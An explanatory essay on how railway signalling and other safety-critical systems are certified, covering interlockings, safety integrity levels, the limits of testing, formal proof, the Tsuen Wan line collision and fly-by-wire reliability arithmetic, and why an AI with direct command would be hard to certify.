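# Certifying AI That Can Take Direct Control of Railway Signalling and Other Safety-Critical Systems

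## How a railway control system is certified today

Railway signalling is the equipment that keeps trains apart and out of each other's path. A train cannot steer, and at speed it often needs more distance to stop than its driver can see, so a person or system outside the train has to decide when it may proceed and on which track. A wrong decision can kill many people. European railways therefore put a new control system into service only after its supplier has produced written evidence that it is safe, an independent assessor has examined that evidence, and the railway has accepted the result. The industry loosely calls this whole process certification.

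The certification process developed around equipment with fixed behaviour: steel bars and levers in the nineteenth century, then electrical relays, and since the 1980s computers running fixed logic. An AI system with authority to move points, clear signals or release brakes, and to choose its own response to a cyberattack, would be a new kind of system to certify.

### One route at a junction

At a junction where a branch leaves a main line, a train for the branch waits at a red signal, which railway staff call a signal at danger. The points ahead of the train are movable rails that send it either straight on or onto the branch. Just beyond the points, the branch crosses the track for trains running in the opposite direction.

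A signaller, who may be at a screen many miles away, requests the route from that signal to the branch. The request goes first to the interlocking, the signalling logic that blocks any combination of points and signals that could bring trains into conflict. In the oldest installations, the interlocking is a grid of steel bars shaped so that pulling one lever locks every lever that conflicts with it. A modern interlocking is a program on special-purpose computers, often stored in memory that staff cannot easily alter.

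The interlocking checks the request against its rules. The request lapses and nothing moves if the crossing track is already reserved for another route, if another route is holding the points in the wrong position, or if the track detection equipment shows a train standing on the points. The signaller can repeat the request later but cannot force the interlocking to accept it.

If the checks succeed, the interlocking locks the route against conflicting requests and drives the motor that moves the points. A stone or a lump of ice can hold the rails open, so the interlocking keeps the signal red until contacts at the points confirm that the rails have reached their position. Once the signal clears, the points stay locked until the train has passed over them. A signaller who cancels the route while the train is approaching can return the signal to red at once, but the points stay locked until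 the train has had time to stop.

The last safeguard is on the train, where protection equipment applies the brakes if the driver misreads or misses a signal. The British version, the Train Protection and Warning System, covers the higher-risk signals and junctions. *Command, Control and Signalling* (2025), a guide from Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, estimates that the system removed about 85 per cent of the main-line risk from trains passing signals at danger. No one has died on the main line from that cause since the 1999 regulations took effect. Newer systems supervise speed throughout the journey, but they depend on correct data about the train. If someone overstates its braking capability, the equipment cannot supervise the stopping point safely.

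The signaller does not have direct command at any point in this sequence. Direct command means authority to move points, clear signals or release brakes without an independent certified check that can block the action. Automatic route-planning software does not have direct command either, because it sends its requests to the same interlocking. An AI with direct command would replace or bypass the interlocking.

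### Hazards and safe states

NEN's *Railway applications* (2018), the Dutch printing of the European signalling standard EN 50129, defines a hazard as a condition that could lead to an accident. Points that can move under a train are one example. Safety engineers try to state hazards narrowly enough to analyse. For the European Train Control System, which sends signalling information to a display in the driver's cab, the ERTMS Users Group (2022) gives the core hazard as a train exceeding the safe speed or distance advised to the system. Risk combines how probable an accident is with how severe it would be.

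A safe state is a condition the system can always fall back to without causing harm. On a railway this usually means trains stopped and signals at danger. Equipment is fail-safe if a failure puts it into the safe state or leaves it there. In *Safety-Critical Systems*, a public lecture on software and safety, Thomas (2017) distinguishes safety from reliability with the example of a car that often fails to start, which is very unreliable but perfectly safe. Railway signalling engineers deliberately accept some loss of reliability in exchange for safety.

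ORR points out that stopping trains controls the immediate risk but causes delay, so railways have procedures for getting traffic moving again while the equipment is still out of order. This "degraded working" has few engineering controls and relies on people following rules and communicating well. Stopping trains therefore keeps the railway safe only for a while, and traffic has to resume with less protection than it has in normal operation.

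In a wrong-side failure, equipment fails into a dangerous condition, such as a signal showing proceed when a train is standing ahead. Engineers still cite the British example of the Clapham Junction collision of December 1988, which followed faulty wiring work. ORR now considers wrong-side failures the main signalling risk and suspects that some go unreported, because in many signal boxes the signaller will notice that a track circuit has missed a train only if they happen to look at the right part of the panel.

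### Random failure, systematic failure and the four levels

A random failure happens when a component breaks or wears out at an unpredictable time. A systematic failure, such as the one at Clapham Junction, comes from a mistake in the specification, design, installation or maintenance, and happens again whenever the same circumstances arise.

Engineers can reduce random failure by duplication, and NEN's text gives the arithmetic. Suppose two identical units must agree before a signal clears. Each fails on average once in 10,000 hours, a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, and the system detects a failed unit and forces the safe state within one hour. A dangerous output then requires the second unit to fail inside that hour. The approximate rate is

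2 × (failure rate)² × (time to detect and make safe) = 2 × (10⁻⁴)² × 1 = 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour,

or once in 50 million hours. If the first fault instead lies hidden for 1,000 hours until a maintenance visit, the pair achieves only about 10⁻⁵ per hour, ten times better than a single unit. Most of the benefit comes from finding the first fault quickly.

All of this assumes that the units fail independently, but two copies of one program do not. If the program contains a flawed rule, both copies produce the same wrong answer from the same inputs, and comparing their outputs does not reveal the error.

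The hazard rate is how often per hour a function fails dangerously, and the tolerable hazard rate is the highest value the railway will accept. The railway duty holder (the body accountable for running the railway), not EN 50129, sets this limit for each hazard, either by estimating the risk to individuals or by comparison with systems already in use. Engineers then divide each tolerable hazard rate among the functions that could cause the hazard. Each function's share determines its safety integrity level (SIL), a grade from 1 to 4 that sets how strict its development must be.

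| SIL | Tolerable dangerous failures, per hour and per function | Equivalent years of continuous running per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 |

The pair of units in the example falls in the SIL 3 range. Cutting the detection time from an hour to ten minutes would lower its rate to about 3 × 10⁻⁹, which is in the SIL 4 range. If a function needs a rate below 10⁻⁹, engineers must split it into independent parts or add other technical or operational safeguards. Functions that can tolerate a rate above 10⁻⁵ fall under a lighter set of requirements called Basic Integrity.

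### The standards, the safety case and the assessor

Three standards from CENELEC, the European electrotechnical standards committee, divide the work between them.

EN 50126 covers the whole system over its whole life. Norway's standards body, NEK (2017), summarises Part 1 as a process for specifying reliability, availability, maintainability and safety, and then demonstrating that the system achieves them. Part 2 gives methods for deriving safety requirements and dividing them among subsystems (NEK, 2017). It allows safety integrity levels (SILs) only for electronic functions, so a rule that staff must follow cannot have one.

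The software standard EN 50716, published as CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), replaces EN 50128, which covered signalling software, and also covers software on board trains. National bodies had until 30 October 2026 to withdraw EN 50128. Under EN 50716, developers must write down what the software has to do, choose techniques suited to its safety integrity level (SIL), and divide the work so that people do not approve their own. A draft amendment, EVS's *Railway Applications* (2026), would clarify the provisions on AI without changing the technical requirements.

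EN 50129 covers the complete electronic signalling system and the evidence for accepting it. CENELEC published the current edition, *Railway Application*, in May 2026, and national versions of the 2018 edition can remain in force alongside it until 31 May 2029. Both editions centre on the safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

A safety case under the 2018 edition has six parts. The first defines the system, down to version numbers. The second and third are reports on quality management and safety management. The fourth is a technical report that explains why the design is safe, including what happens when components fail. The fifth covers other safety cases on which this one relies, and the sixth is the conclusion. The argument holds only within the external conditions listed in the specification, such as temperature, vibration and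 electrical interference. According to NEN's text, safety outside those conditions is "not assured" unless the designers have taken special measures.

EN 50129 does not specify who writes the safety case. The supplier usually does, since the railway must receive it before handover. Suppliers can divide the work by writing one case for a generic interlocking product, another for a class of stations that use it, and a short one for each station with its own track layout. Other railways may accept the generic cases without reassessing them, but never the case for a specific station.

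The people who check the work must be independent of those who do it. A designer must not verify or validate the same system. At SIL 3 and SIL 4, the validator, who confirms that the finished system is fit for its intended use, must not report to the project manager. An independent safety assessor from outside the project team chooses the assessment methods, such as interviews, audits and watching tests, and writes a separate report. The assessor may work for the supplier or the railway, because independence depends more on the reporting line than on the employer, but neither the project manager nor the team may have any control over the assessor's judgement. The duty holder then accepts or declines the system, subject to any further requirements in national law. In Britain, ORR authorises equipment into service.

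Acceptance applies to one version. If a later change could affect safety, the supplier has to repeat the relevant part of the process and update the safety case. CENELEC's software standard, EN 50716, acknowledges that this can conflict with cybersecurity, because a security threat may call for a fast update, while safety-related software needs thorough development, testing and approval before anyone installs it. EN 50716 and EN 50129 both leave cybersecurity requirements to other standards, and the 2018 edition of EN 50129 treats the probability of an attack as infeasible to calculate.

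### Why software earns its SIL through its development

Nobody measures software to determine its SIL, although the table of SILs suggests otherwise. Software does not wear out, so there are no component records from which to calculate a failure rate, and CENELEC classes every software fault as systematic. CENELEC also acknowledges that nobody knows how to prove that safety-related software of moderate or greater complexity is free of faults, especially in its specification and design.

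A software SIL therefore prescribes a way of working. Tables in EN 50716 grade techniques for each level, covering matters such as how to write requirements, which programming languages to use and how much of the code the tests must exercise. A team that omits a highly recommended technique has to record why, unless it uses an approved combination of others. The required techniques are the same for SIL 1 and SIL 2, and the same for SIL 3 and SIL 4, even though the tolerable failure rates for SIL 3 and SIL 4 differ by a factor of ten.

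Under EN 50129, a team that has followed the methods for a given SIL need not count systematic failures, including software faults, when it shows that a function meets its tolerable failure rate. A figure of 10⁻⁹ in a safety case therefore covers only hardware failures, and confidence in the development process is a separate part of the case. Achieving the SIL requires both meeting the target rate and following the process.

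Thomas disputes part of the reasoning. He argues that a bug may be certain to cause a failure under the right inputs, but those inputs arrive unpredictably, so software can meaningfully be given a probability of failure per hour. He adds that such failures are common enough that ignoring them in certification would be hard to justify. However, demonstrating a SIL 4 rate by running the software would take far longer than any test programme. Certification therefore relies on process, which does not catch every error. ORR reports incidents in which software errors passed through testing and commissioning unnoticed. Some were in the data that adapts a system to its location, and others occurred where no one had made clear who was responsible for assurance.

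This kind of confidence also requires a description of what the software should do. CENELEC defines testing as running software under controlled conditions and comparing its behaviour with its requirements specification. At a more basic level, EN 50129 defines a function as an action with "a defined output in response to a defined input".

### The argument against certifying an AI in command

From this account of certification it is possible to build an argument that an AI in direct command could not pass.

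1. Engineers specify the behaviour of a signalling system in advance. For each input and each state of the equipment, the specification fixes the output.
2. That behaviour is finite. A junction has a limited number of points, signals and track sections, each with a few possible states, and the interlocking can issue only a fixed set of commands.
3. Because the behaviour is specified and finite, engineers can test it or prove that it obeys its safety rules, even if tests in practice reach only some of the combinations.
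4. When the system fails, it goes to a safe state: signals return to danger and trains stop.
5. Now give an AI direct command and let it compose its own response to a cyberattack. No one has specified that response in advance, no finite list contains it, and testers and provers have no complete set of behaviours to work on. The AI may also fail without reaching a safe state.
6. An assessor therefore cannot certify the AI on the grounds that support the certification of an interlocking.

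The argument concerns open-ended responses, which the system chooses or composes during operation. If a system instead picked from a list fixed at certification, such as "put all signals to danger" or "hand control to the neighbouring signal box", engineers could specify and test its behaviour, however clever the method of picking.

The safe state is in doubt for a different reason. Signals can still go to danger and brakes can still apply, whatever software is in charge. But an AI with direct command might choose another action during an attack, perhaps to keep a train from stopping in a smoke-filled tunnel, and no independent check could block it. A separate certified device with the power to stop trains would restore the safe state, but the AI would then no longer have direct command.

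## What is tested and what is proved in a computer-based interlocking

Testers cannot check every combination of inputs and internal states in a computer-based interlocking of any real size, although the number is finite. Signalling engineers instead test a selection of cases and give reasons why the rest should be safe. For some installations, they also prove mathematically that the logic cannot break certain rules. An assessor therefore cannot reject an AI merely because nobody can test it exhaustively, since nobody can exhaustively test the equipment it would replace.

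### Counting the cases

Robin Lee of Park Signalling, a British signalling company, described the problem of testing an interlocking in a paper to the Institution of Railway Signal Engineers in March 2022. Testers do much of their work away from the track, according to a report on the paper in the trade magazine Rail Engineer. They connect the interlocking to a simulator that stands in for the trackside equipment, set routes and watch the results on a panel. Once the real equipment is in place, testers inspect and test the whole system again on site, because no simulator can show whether a point motor is wired correctly or is in the right location.

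Lee said that testers can cover every case only when the logic is simple. A relay, an electrically operated switch, has two states that depend on one input, so a tester can try both, although the relay passes briefly through a third state while its contacts are moving. Lee also gave the example of an interlocking with 30 train detection inputs, each showing whether one section of track is clear or occupied. These inputs have 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824, possible combinations.

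| Two-state inputs | Combinations | Time at one test a second | Time at a million tests a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 17 minutes | 1 millisecond |
| 30 | 1.07 × 10⁹ | 34 years | 18 minutes |
| 60 | 1.15 × 10¹⁸ | 36.5 billion years | 36,500 years |
| 100 | 1.27 × 10³⁰ | 4 × 10²² years | 4 × 10¹⁶ years |

A fast simulator could test every combination of 30 inputs in 18 minutes. It could not do the same for a hundred inputs in any practical time, and a large station has more than a hundred things to detect. The table also leaves out the interlocking's memory. An interlocking stores which routes it has locked and which timers are running, so the same 30 inputs can require different outputs at different moments. The order of inputs matters too, and two successive readings of the same 30 inputs give 2⁶⁰ possible sequences, as in the third row of the table.

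*Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) estimates that real British main-line interlockings have around 2²⁰⁰⁰ potentially reachable states. That number has 603 digits, so even much faster computers could not check the states one by one.

Besides speed, testing is limited by the need for someone to know the correct result. For a conventional signal, the tester has to decide whether it should be red or green. Newer systems that send instructions to a display in the cab produce much longer outputs, which Lee pointed out are harder for people to check by hand.

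### The assumption that unrelated functions stay unrelated

Testers reduce the number of cases by assuming that an input affects only the functions it is meant to affect. Suppose the 30 track sections fall into five groups of six, each in a different part of the station. If the groups do not influence each other, testers can check each group separately, which reduces the number of tests from 1.07 billion to 5 × 2⁶ = 320.

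The assumption is usually reasonable, because a track section at one end of a station should not affect points at the other end. But if a programmer has linked them by mistake, the fault will appear only in combinations that the testers decided to skip.

Engineers rely on the same assumption when they change an interlocking that is already in service. Regression testing means repeating tests after a change to check that what used to work still does. The industry accepts repeating only the tests for functions related to the change. Lee warned that this practice becomes riskier as systems grow more complex. With the institution's International Technical Committee, Lee recommended that each project write a regression test plan that lists what the testers will repeat, what they will leave out, and why the parts they don't retest remain safe. The evidence for those parts is then a written argument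 that the change could not have affected them.

Under the European Train Control System, tests cover an even smaller share of the possible cases. In its radio-based versions, a train reports its position to a computer called a radio block centre, which sends back a movement authority, meaning permission to run as far as a stated point. The train reports its position to the nearest metre or tenth of a metre, so on ten kilometres of line it can report 10,000 or 100,000 different positions. Two trains can report 100 million or 10 billion pairs of positions. Ten conventional track sections on the same line would have only 1,024 combinations of clear and occupied. Temporary speed restrictions further multiply the number of possible messages.

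One remedy Lee suggested was fuzz testing, in which a program feeds a system random or malformed inputs. Applied to signalling, the program would issue random signaller's commands and move simulated trains in random but legal ways, while a monitor watched for any breach of a fixed rule, such as points moving under a train. Testers would not need to work out the correct result of each test in advance, and the program would try combinations they had not thought of. The tests would still be only a sample, and a very small one compared with 2²⁰⁰⁰.

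### The case for full coverage

In a July 2019 discussion on a mailing list for system safety specialists, the engineer Olwen Morgan disagreed that interlockings are so hard to test. Morgan (2019), in *Interesting new publication about safety for autonomous vehicles*, proposed listing an interlocking's safe states in a table and allowing the software only to move from one safe state to another. A design with a list of states and permitted moves between them is called a state machine. Morgan expected that tests could readily reach 100 per cent transition coverage, meaning that they would exercise every permitted move at least once. Morgan judged even the most complex junctions on the London Underground, between South Kensington and Earl's Court, to be towards the lower end of complexity for systems of this type.

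Morgan and Lee counted different things. Thirty devices with two positions each have 2³⁰ combined states. They have only 60 kinds of change, because each device can switch in either direction, and a tester could try all 60 in an afternoon.

Each change would then have been tried from only one of the many states in which it can happen. Such testing finds a change that never works or always does the wrong thing, but it can miss one that works from one state and fails from another. Morgan suggested dealing with this by keeping the table of states small and explicit. That is sound advice for a new design, but Morgan made the suggestion on a mailing list and reported no trial of it. The British interlockings that Iliasov and colleagues studied have around 10,000 possible state updates, few enough to test one by one, but far more states from which each update might start.

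### Proving a rule for a small junction

Formal proof avoids this difficulty by showing mathematically that a model or program satisfies a stated rule in every reachable state, including states that no one has tested.

Suppose a junction has one set of points, one signal in front of them and one track section over them. The signal is red or green, the points are still or moving, and the track is clear or occupied, so there are eight combinations. The junction starts with the signal red, the points still and the track clear. Only six changes are possible.

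| Change | Condition for the change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Points start to move | Points still, signal red, track clear | Points moving |
| Points finish moving | Points moving | Points still |
| Signal clears | Signal red, points still, track clear | Signal green |
| Signal goes back to red | Signal green | Signal red |
| Train enters | Signal green | Track occupied, signal red |
| Train leaves | Track occupied | Track clear |

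The aim is to prove that the points never move under a train. A rule that must hold in every state is an invariant, and this one says:

*If the points are moving, the track is clear.*

Proof by induction requires showing that the rule holds at the start, and that if it holds before any of the six changes, it also holds after that change. The rule must then hold after any number of these changes, in any order.

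For this rule the method fails at "train enters". Consider the state in which the signal is green, the points are moving and the track is clear. The rule holds there, since the track is clear. But the green signal lets a train in, and the points are then moving under it. The junction can never actually get into that state, but the rule as written does not exclude it. The remedy is to prove something stronger:

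*If the points are moving, the track is clear and the signal is red.*

At the start the points are still, so the stronger rule holds. The six changes then go as follows.

1. Points start to move. The condition requires a red signal and a clear track, and neither changes, so the rule holds afterwards.
2. Points finish moving. The points are now still, so the rule requires nothing.
3. Signal clears. This can happen only while the points are still, and they stay still.
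4. Signal goes back to red. The signal was green, so by the rule the points were still, and they stay still.
5. Train enters. The signal was green, so again the points were still, and they do not move.
6. Train leaves. The track was occupied, so by the rule the points were still, and they stay still.

That completes the proof. If a programmer had forgotten to require a clear track before moving the points, step 1 would have failed and shown the engineer an example of the danger, in which the signal is red, the points are still and the track is occupied, and then a command is given to move the points.

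A tester could try all eight states here, so the proof saves work only when the junction is larger. Adding 100 track sections elsewhere in the station multiplies the number of states by 2¹⁰⁰ but adds only 200 changes, since each new section can become occupied or clear. A computer can instantly check that none of those changes alters the signal, the points or the track in the rule. The whole proof then has 206 steps, and it also checks that the rest of the station has no effect on these points, which testers have to assume.

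The proof holds regardless of who asks for the points to move, or why. The conditions in the table would prevent a movement under a train whether the request came from a signaller, a timetable program or an AI. An AI with direct command could move the points without meeting those conditions, and step 1 would fail. Someone would then have to prove that the AI itself never moves the points at the wrong moment. Researchers have managed this kind of proof for some small neural networks.

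### Proof at full size

Iliasov and colleagues built SafeCap, a tool that carries out this kind of proof on Solid State Interlocking, a British design from the 1980s that is still the main type of computer-based interlocking on British main lines. Every installation runs the same core software and a site-specific program that signalling engineers write for the local track layout. The computer repeatedly reads the state of the track equipment, works out the responses, and sends out commands. SafeCap examines the second step, when the site-specific program runs.

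One of SafeCap's invariants is almost the same as the one for the small junction. Whenever the program commands points to a new position, every track section over those points must be proved clear. The tool has about 50 such invariants, and with 10,000 possible state updates that makes roughly 500,000 checks. It handles nearly all of them automatically. The prover fails on fewer than one in 10,000 of the provable checks, and these failures appear as false alarms.

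By 2021 the team had used SafeCap on 26 British interlockings, six as trials and 20 for live projects. In the trials the tool consistently found known errors, some planted deliberately, and it took minutes where manual checking or testing would have taken weeks. It also reported what the team calls vulnerabilities, places where the program is safe only because of another rule, perhaps for a different part of the layout. An engineer who edited apparently unrelated data could make such a program dangerous without noticing. Regression testing depends on engineers recognising which functions are related, which is hard in these cases.

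The railway used SafeCap in an advisory role, alongside manual checks and tests, while the team worked on a safety case for using it in place of some of them.

### Paris Métro line 14

SafeCap checks a program after engineers have written it, whereas developers using the B method, which dates from the late 1980s, build the proof as they write the program. They begin with an abstract specification, written using sets and logic, that states what must be true of the result without fixing how to compute it. They then write more detailed versions, ending with one close enough to ordinary code for a tool to translate. At each stage another tool generates proof obligations, which are statements that must be true if the detailed version does only what the abstract one allows. The developers must prove all of them.

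The first major industrial use was line 14 of the Paris Métro, a driverless line that opened in October 1998. Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues (2020) report in *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* that its developers wrote more than 110,000 lines of B, from which they obtained 86,000 lines of Ada code. After the proof was complete, functional, integration and on-site tests found no bugs in that software, and none had appeared in more than 20 years of service.

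Lecomte and colleagues work for ClearSy, which develops the main software tool for B, so they have an interest in the method's reputation. Still, the record is hard to dismiss, because a serious fault on a busy driverless line would be difficult to hide, and the industry kept using the method. Siemens adapted the line 14 product for other metros, most recently line 4 in Paris, according to Leuschel's *Programming in B* (2024). Alstom uses B to generate code for a product that runs on around 100 lines.

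The proof work is large but manageable. Lecomte and colleagues report 23,000 proof obligations for a typical automatic train pilot, the onboard software that triggers the emergency brake if a train goes too fast. The tool proved 83 per cent of them automatically, which left about 3,900 for people to guide by hand. The proofs did not cover the project's 110,000 lines of handwritten code for functions that were not safety-critical. For a later project, the VAL shuttle at Roissy airport near Paris, Atelier B's *Using B as a High Level Programming Language* (2021) lists 43,600 proof obligations for 158,000 lines of Ada, 97 per cent of them proved automatically.

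### Where the proof stops

A proof of the interlocking software does not cover the equipment and wiring connected to it. Lee gave the example of the contacts that detect the position of a set of points. A proof may show that the interlocking never clears a signal until those contacts indicate that the rails are in place, but it cannot show that the installers attached the contacts to the right points. It also cannot show that the boundary of a track section is in the right place. If the boundary is misplaced, a train can stand outside the section, which then reads as clear, while still partly obstructing the next line. Iliasov and colleagues leave these matters to other safety cases, which cover the hardware and the wiring at each site. A proof of the signalling logic would not have prevented the Clapham Junction collision, which followed a wiring fault.

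The specification may also be wrong, as it is for the small junction above. In the junction's table, a train enters only when the signal is green. Suppose the signaller returns the signal to red when a fast train is 50 metres away. The table now allows the points to move, since the signal is red and the track is clear, but the train cannot stop and runs past the signal onto moving points. The junction is dangerous even though every step of the proof is valid. Real interlockings keep the points locked until an approaching train has had time to stop, but only because engineers knew about the danger and added that rule.

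Iliasov and colleagues use SafeCap to check the program against signalling principles that experts have worked out over many years. They do not try to prove that trains never collide, because drivers sometimes misjudge their braking and some movements, such as coupling two trains, require trains to share a section of track. The signalling principles differ between regions and change over time, so the value of the proof depends on the quality of the experts' current list.

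The data need checking as well. Automatic train pilots calculate braking partly from the slope of the track, so a correct program given the wrong slope can brake too late. Lecomte and colleagues describe projects in which people had to check 100,000 items of data against 1,000 rules, which usually took more than six months, while the data kept changing. Engineers now write the rules in B's mathematical language and a computer checks the data against them in minutes, but the rules take time to write and independent engineers have to check them.

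Finally, the verification tools can be wrong. *Safe and Secure Future AI-Driven Railway Technologies* (Seisenberger, ter Beek and colleagues, 2022) notes that researchers have found bugs in several of them. The paper discusses model checking, an alternative to the induction above in which a program systematically explores the states of a model. A model checker that finds a fault produces an example that engineers can inspect, but one that finds none usually reports only that result, which leaves an assessor without supporting evidence. Seisenberger and colleagues propose that the tool should also produce a certificate that a second, much simpler program can check. So far this works only for some kinds of model checking.

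Although Lecomte and colleagues have used B successfully, they say that a formal method does not demonstrate safety by itself. Demonstrating safety also requires an analysis of how the hardware can fail and a correct system-level specification.

### The Tsuen Wan line collision

At 2.44 a.m. on 18 March 2019, two trains collided outside Central station on Hong Kong's Tsuen Wan line during a drill with a new signalling system, while the line was closed to passengers. A train arriving at 19 kilometres an hour hit the side of a train leaving at 31 kilometres an hour, on a crossover that both had to use. Three cars of the departing train were damaged, and the first car of the arriving train partly derailed. The driver of the arriving train pressed the emergency stop button too late to prevent the collision. Both drivers went to hospital and left the same day.

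Hong Kong's railway safety regulator, the Electrical and Mechanical Services Department (EMSD), traced the collision to a programming error in a backup computer (*Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing*, 2019).

In the new system, trains reported their positions by radio to a zone computer, which calculated safe distances and prevented more than one train from entering a crossover at the same time. Most such systems have two zone computers. Computer A controls the zone, and computer B holds an identical, constantly updated copy of its data, ready to take over. The Tsuen Wan system had a third, computer C, in case A and B both failed. The railway operator, MTR Corporation, had requested the third computer in order to meet strict targets for keeping trains running.

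If C had copied everything from A, bad data that made A and B fail could have made C fail too. The designers therefore withheld six categories of data from C. One of these described the conflict zones, where two routes cross or join. When C took over, it was meant to rebuild this information from live track readings and fixed data in its own store.

In July 2017 the contractor, a joint venture of Alstom and Thales, changed the software. After the change, the routine that combined the two sets of data did not run when C took over. On the night of the drill, staff simulated the failure of A and B with 34 trains on the line, to practise running a peak-hour service under C. C's data did not mark the crossover at Central as a place where trains could conflict, so the protection system did not keep the second train out.

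A further mistake was that the software did not prevent C from taking control while its conflict protection was missing, according to MTR's own investigation panel, whose findings Tang (2019) reposted in English. If C had been unable to take over, the trains would presumably have lost their permission to move and stopped safely.

The contractor had tested the system extensively. Six weeks before the collision, MTR Corporation's *Progress on Upgrading Signalling System for Railway Lines* (2019) reported to Hong Kong's legislators that the Tsuen Wan project had completed more than 10,000 kilometres of train runs and more than 10,000 software tests. MTR then held eight drills without a collision. The collision happened in the ninth, the only drill that the schedule described as a zone computer failure.

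EMSD found that neither the factory tests nor the on-site tests had included a full simulation of conflicting routes with A and B out of action and C in control. This was partly because the test writers worked from design documents that listed some of the data C would not receive from A but did not mention the conflict zones. They therefore had no stated requirement to test. The contractor's risk assessment did not fully cover C either, although none of the supplier's other systems had a third computer.

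A single well-chosen test would have found the fault. After the collision, investigators ran the same software through the same situation on simulators in Hong Kong and at the contractor's development centre in Toronto, and the simulated trains collided too. But testing a switchover to C would not necessarily have been enough, which is the weakness of transition coverage. If no two trains had been competing for the crossover at the time, the switchover would have looked normal.

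Roderick Smith, a professor at Imperial College London whom EMSD engaged as an expert, doubted that testing away from the railway could reveal everything complex software might do. Smith thought a simulation was only as good as the range of situations foreseen in the risk assessment. EMSD concluded that, because C was a new and non-standard design, the contractor should have simulated it as fully as possible, regardless of what the development documents included or omitted.

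A formal proof might have caught the error, since it would have had to show that an invariant such as "no two trains have permission to enter the crossover" still held after the switch to C. But it would have helped only if the model included the switch and C's incomplete data. The engineers had already left the conflict zones out of one description of the system and could have left them out of the model too.

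The case is partly about people not following a certification process. EMSD's consultants concluded that the contractor's management of requirements, safety and software development breached the European railway standards named in its contract. An independent safety assessor had raised concerns in October 2018 and repeated them twice in early 2019, warning of an unacceptably high chance that hidden faults would cause an unsafe event. MTR postponed the opening but continued the drills. The assessor's remit covered safety in passenger service, not readiness for testing with trains, and no one clearly told MTR to stop. A separate team's software audit, due in February 2019, ran late. EMSD thought the audit might have found the error, but its consultants thought the audit might have missed it.

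Still, this software had fixed behaviour and was written to a specification, and anyone on the project could have read the faulty code. The error remained for 20 months, through repeated checks, in a state that the system would enter only after two other computers had failed. An AI that took control during a cyberattack would also act in rare conditions with part of the system out of action. If it composed its own response, testers would have no design document from which to write the missing test.

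MTR suspended the trials, and the contractor replaced its software team. The Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Updated background brief on upgrading signalling system for railway lines* (2021) records the decision to open the new system with computers A and B only and to reconsider C later. The line changed over on 15 March 2026, almost seven years after the collision. By then each train had covered at least 200 kilometres under the new system in 18 months of trials, according to RTHK's *New Tsuen Wan Line signalling system to go live Mar 15* (2026), and MTR kept the old signalling available in case it had to switch back.

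## Fly-by-wire aircraft and the arithmetic of one failure in a billion hours

Before the Tsuen Wan collision, MTR had held eight drills with the new signalling system without an accident. Engineers can calculate how much such a record demonstrates, which depends on how rare failures have to be. They have argued about this calculation most for airliners, where the worst failures may happen no more than about once in a billion hours.

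In a fly-by-wire aircraft such as the Airbus A320, the pilot's stick sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. An aircraft in flight has no safe state comparable to a stopped train, so the computers have to keep working.

### Where the figure comes from

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) classes a failure as catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. No single failure may have that effect, and every catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable". The FAA's compliance circular, *AC 25.1309-1B* (2024), defines this as so unlikely that it is not expected to happen in the whole operating life of all aircraft of the type. It gives a probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less, which is the strict end of SIL 4.

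Thomas repeats a common derivation of the one-in-a-billion figure. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about 10 million hours. If each has ten critical systems, and each system can fail catastrophically in ten ways, there are 100 possible failures. For none of them to be likely in 10 million hours, each must occur less than about once in a billion hours. Modern fleets are much larger, so this limit is not too strict. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the chance of at least one catastrophic failure at about one in ten for a single system on 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

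The FAA treats the number as an aid to judgement, and a calculation that meets it may not be sufficient evidence. In the circular, the FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible or impractical, and recommends development assurance instead. Like the railway's SILs, development assurance applies stricter methods where failure would be worse, but it doesn't establish whether the finished software achieves 10⁻⁹. In *A brief update on inevitable doubt*, Strigini (2025) recalls that Littlewood began asking in the 1980s how Airbus had got from that requirement to the claim that it had been met.

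### How long a failure-free test must last

If a system fails dangerously at a constant average rate of λ per hour, its chance of getting through one hour safely is about 1 − λ, and its chance of getting through T hours safely is about (1 − λ)ᵀ. For small λ, this is very nearly e^(−λT).

Now suppose the system has run for T hours without a dangerous failure. If its true rate were λ or worse, the chance of such a clean record would be at most e^(−λT). To claim with confidence C that the rate is below λ, an assessor needs that chance to be no more than 1 − C. The shortest sufficient test satisfies

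e^(−λT) = 1 − C, which gives T = −ln(1 − C) / λ.

At 95 per cent confidence, −ln(0.05) is 3.0, so the test must last three times the average interval between failures that the assessor wants to rule out.

| Rate to demonstrate, per hour | Failure-free hours at 95% confidence | One unit running continuously | 1,000 units running continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ (airliner limit) | 3.0 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |
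| 10⁻⁸ (upper limit of SIL 4) | 300 million | 34,200 years | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁷ (upper limit of SIL 3) | 30 million | 3,420 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁶ (upper limit of SIL 2) | 3 million | 342 years | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁵ (upper limit of SIL 1) | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |

At 99 per cent confidence the multiplier rises from 3.0 to 4.6. A single failure during the test does not rule out the claim, but it raises the multiplier at 95 per cent confidence to 4.7. That figure applies only if nobody changes the software in response.

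Good systems can also fail the test. A system that fails at a rate of exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour has only a 5 per cent chance of completing 3 billion hours without a failure. To have a 95 per cent chance, it would need a failure rate about 58 times lower than the limit.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), reached a similar result at NASA's Langley Research Center. They set a stricter target, a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure over an entire ten-hour flight. A tester running one system that just met this target would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years.

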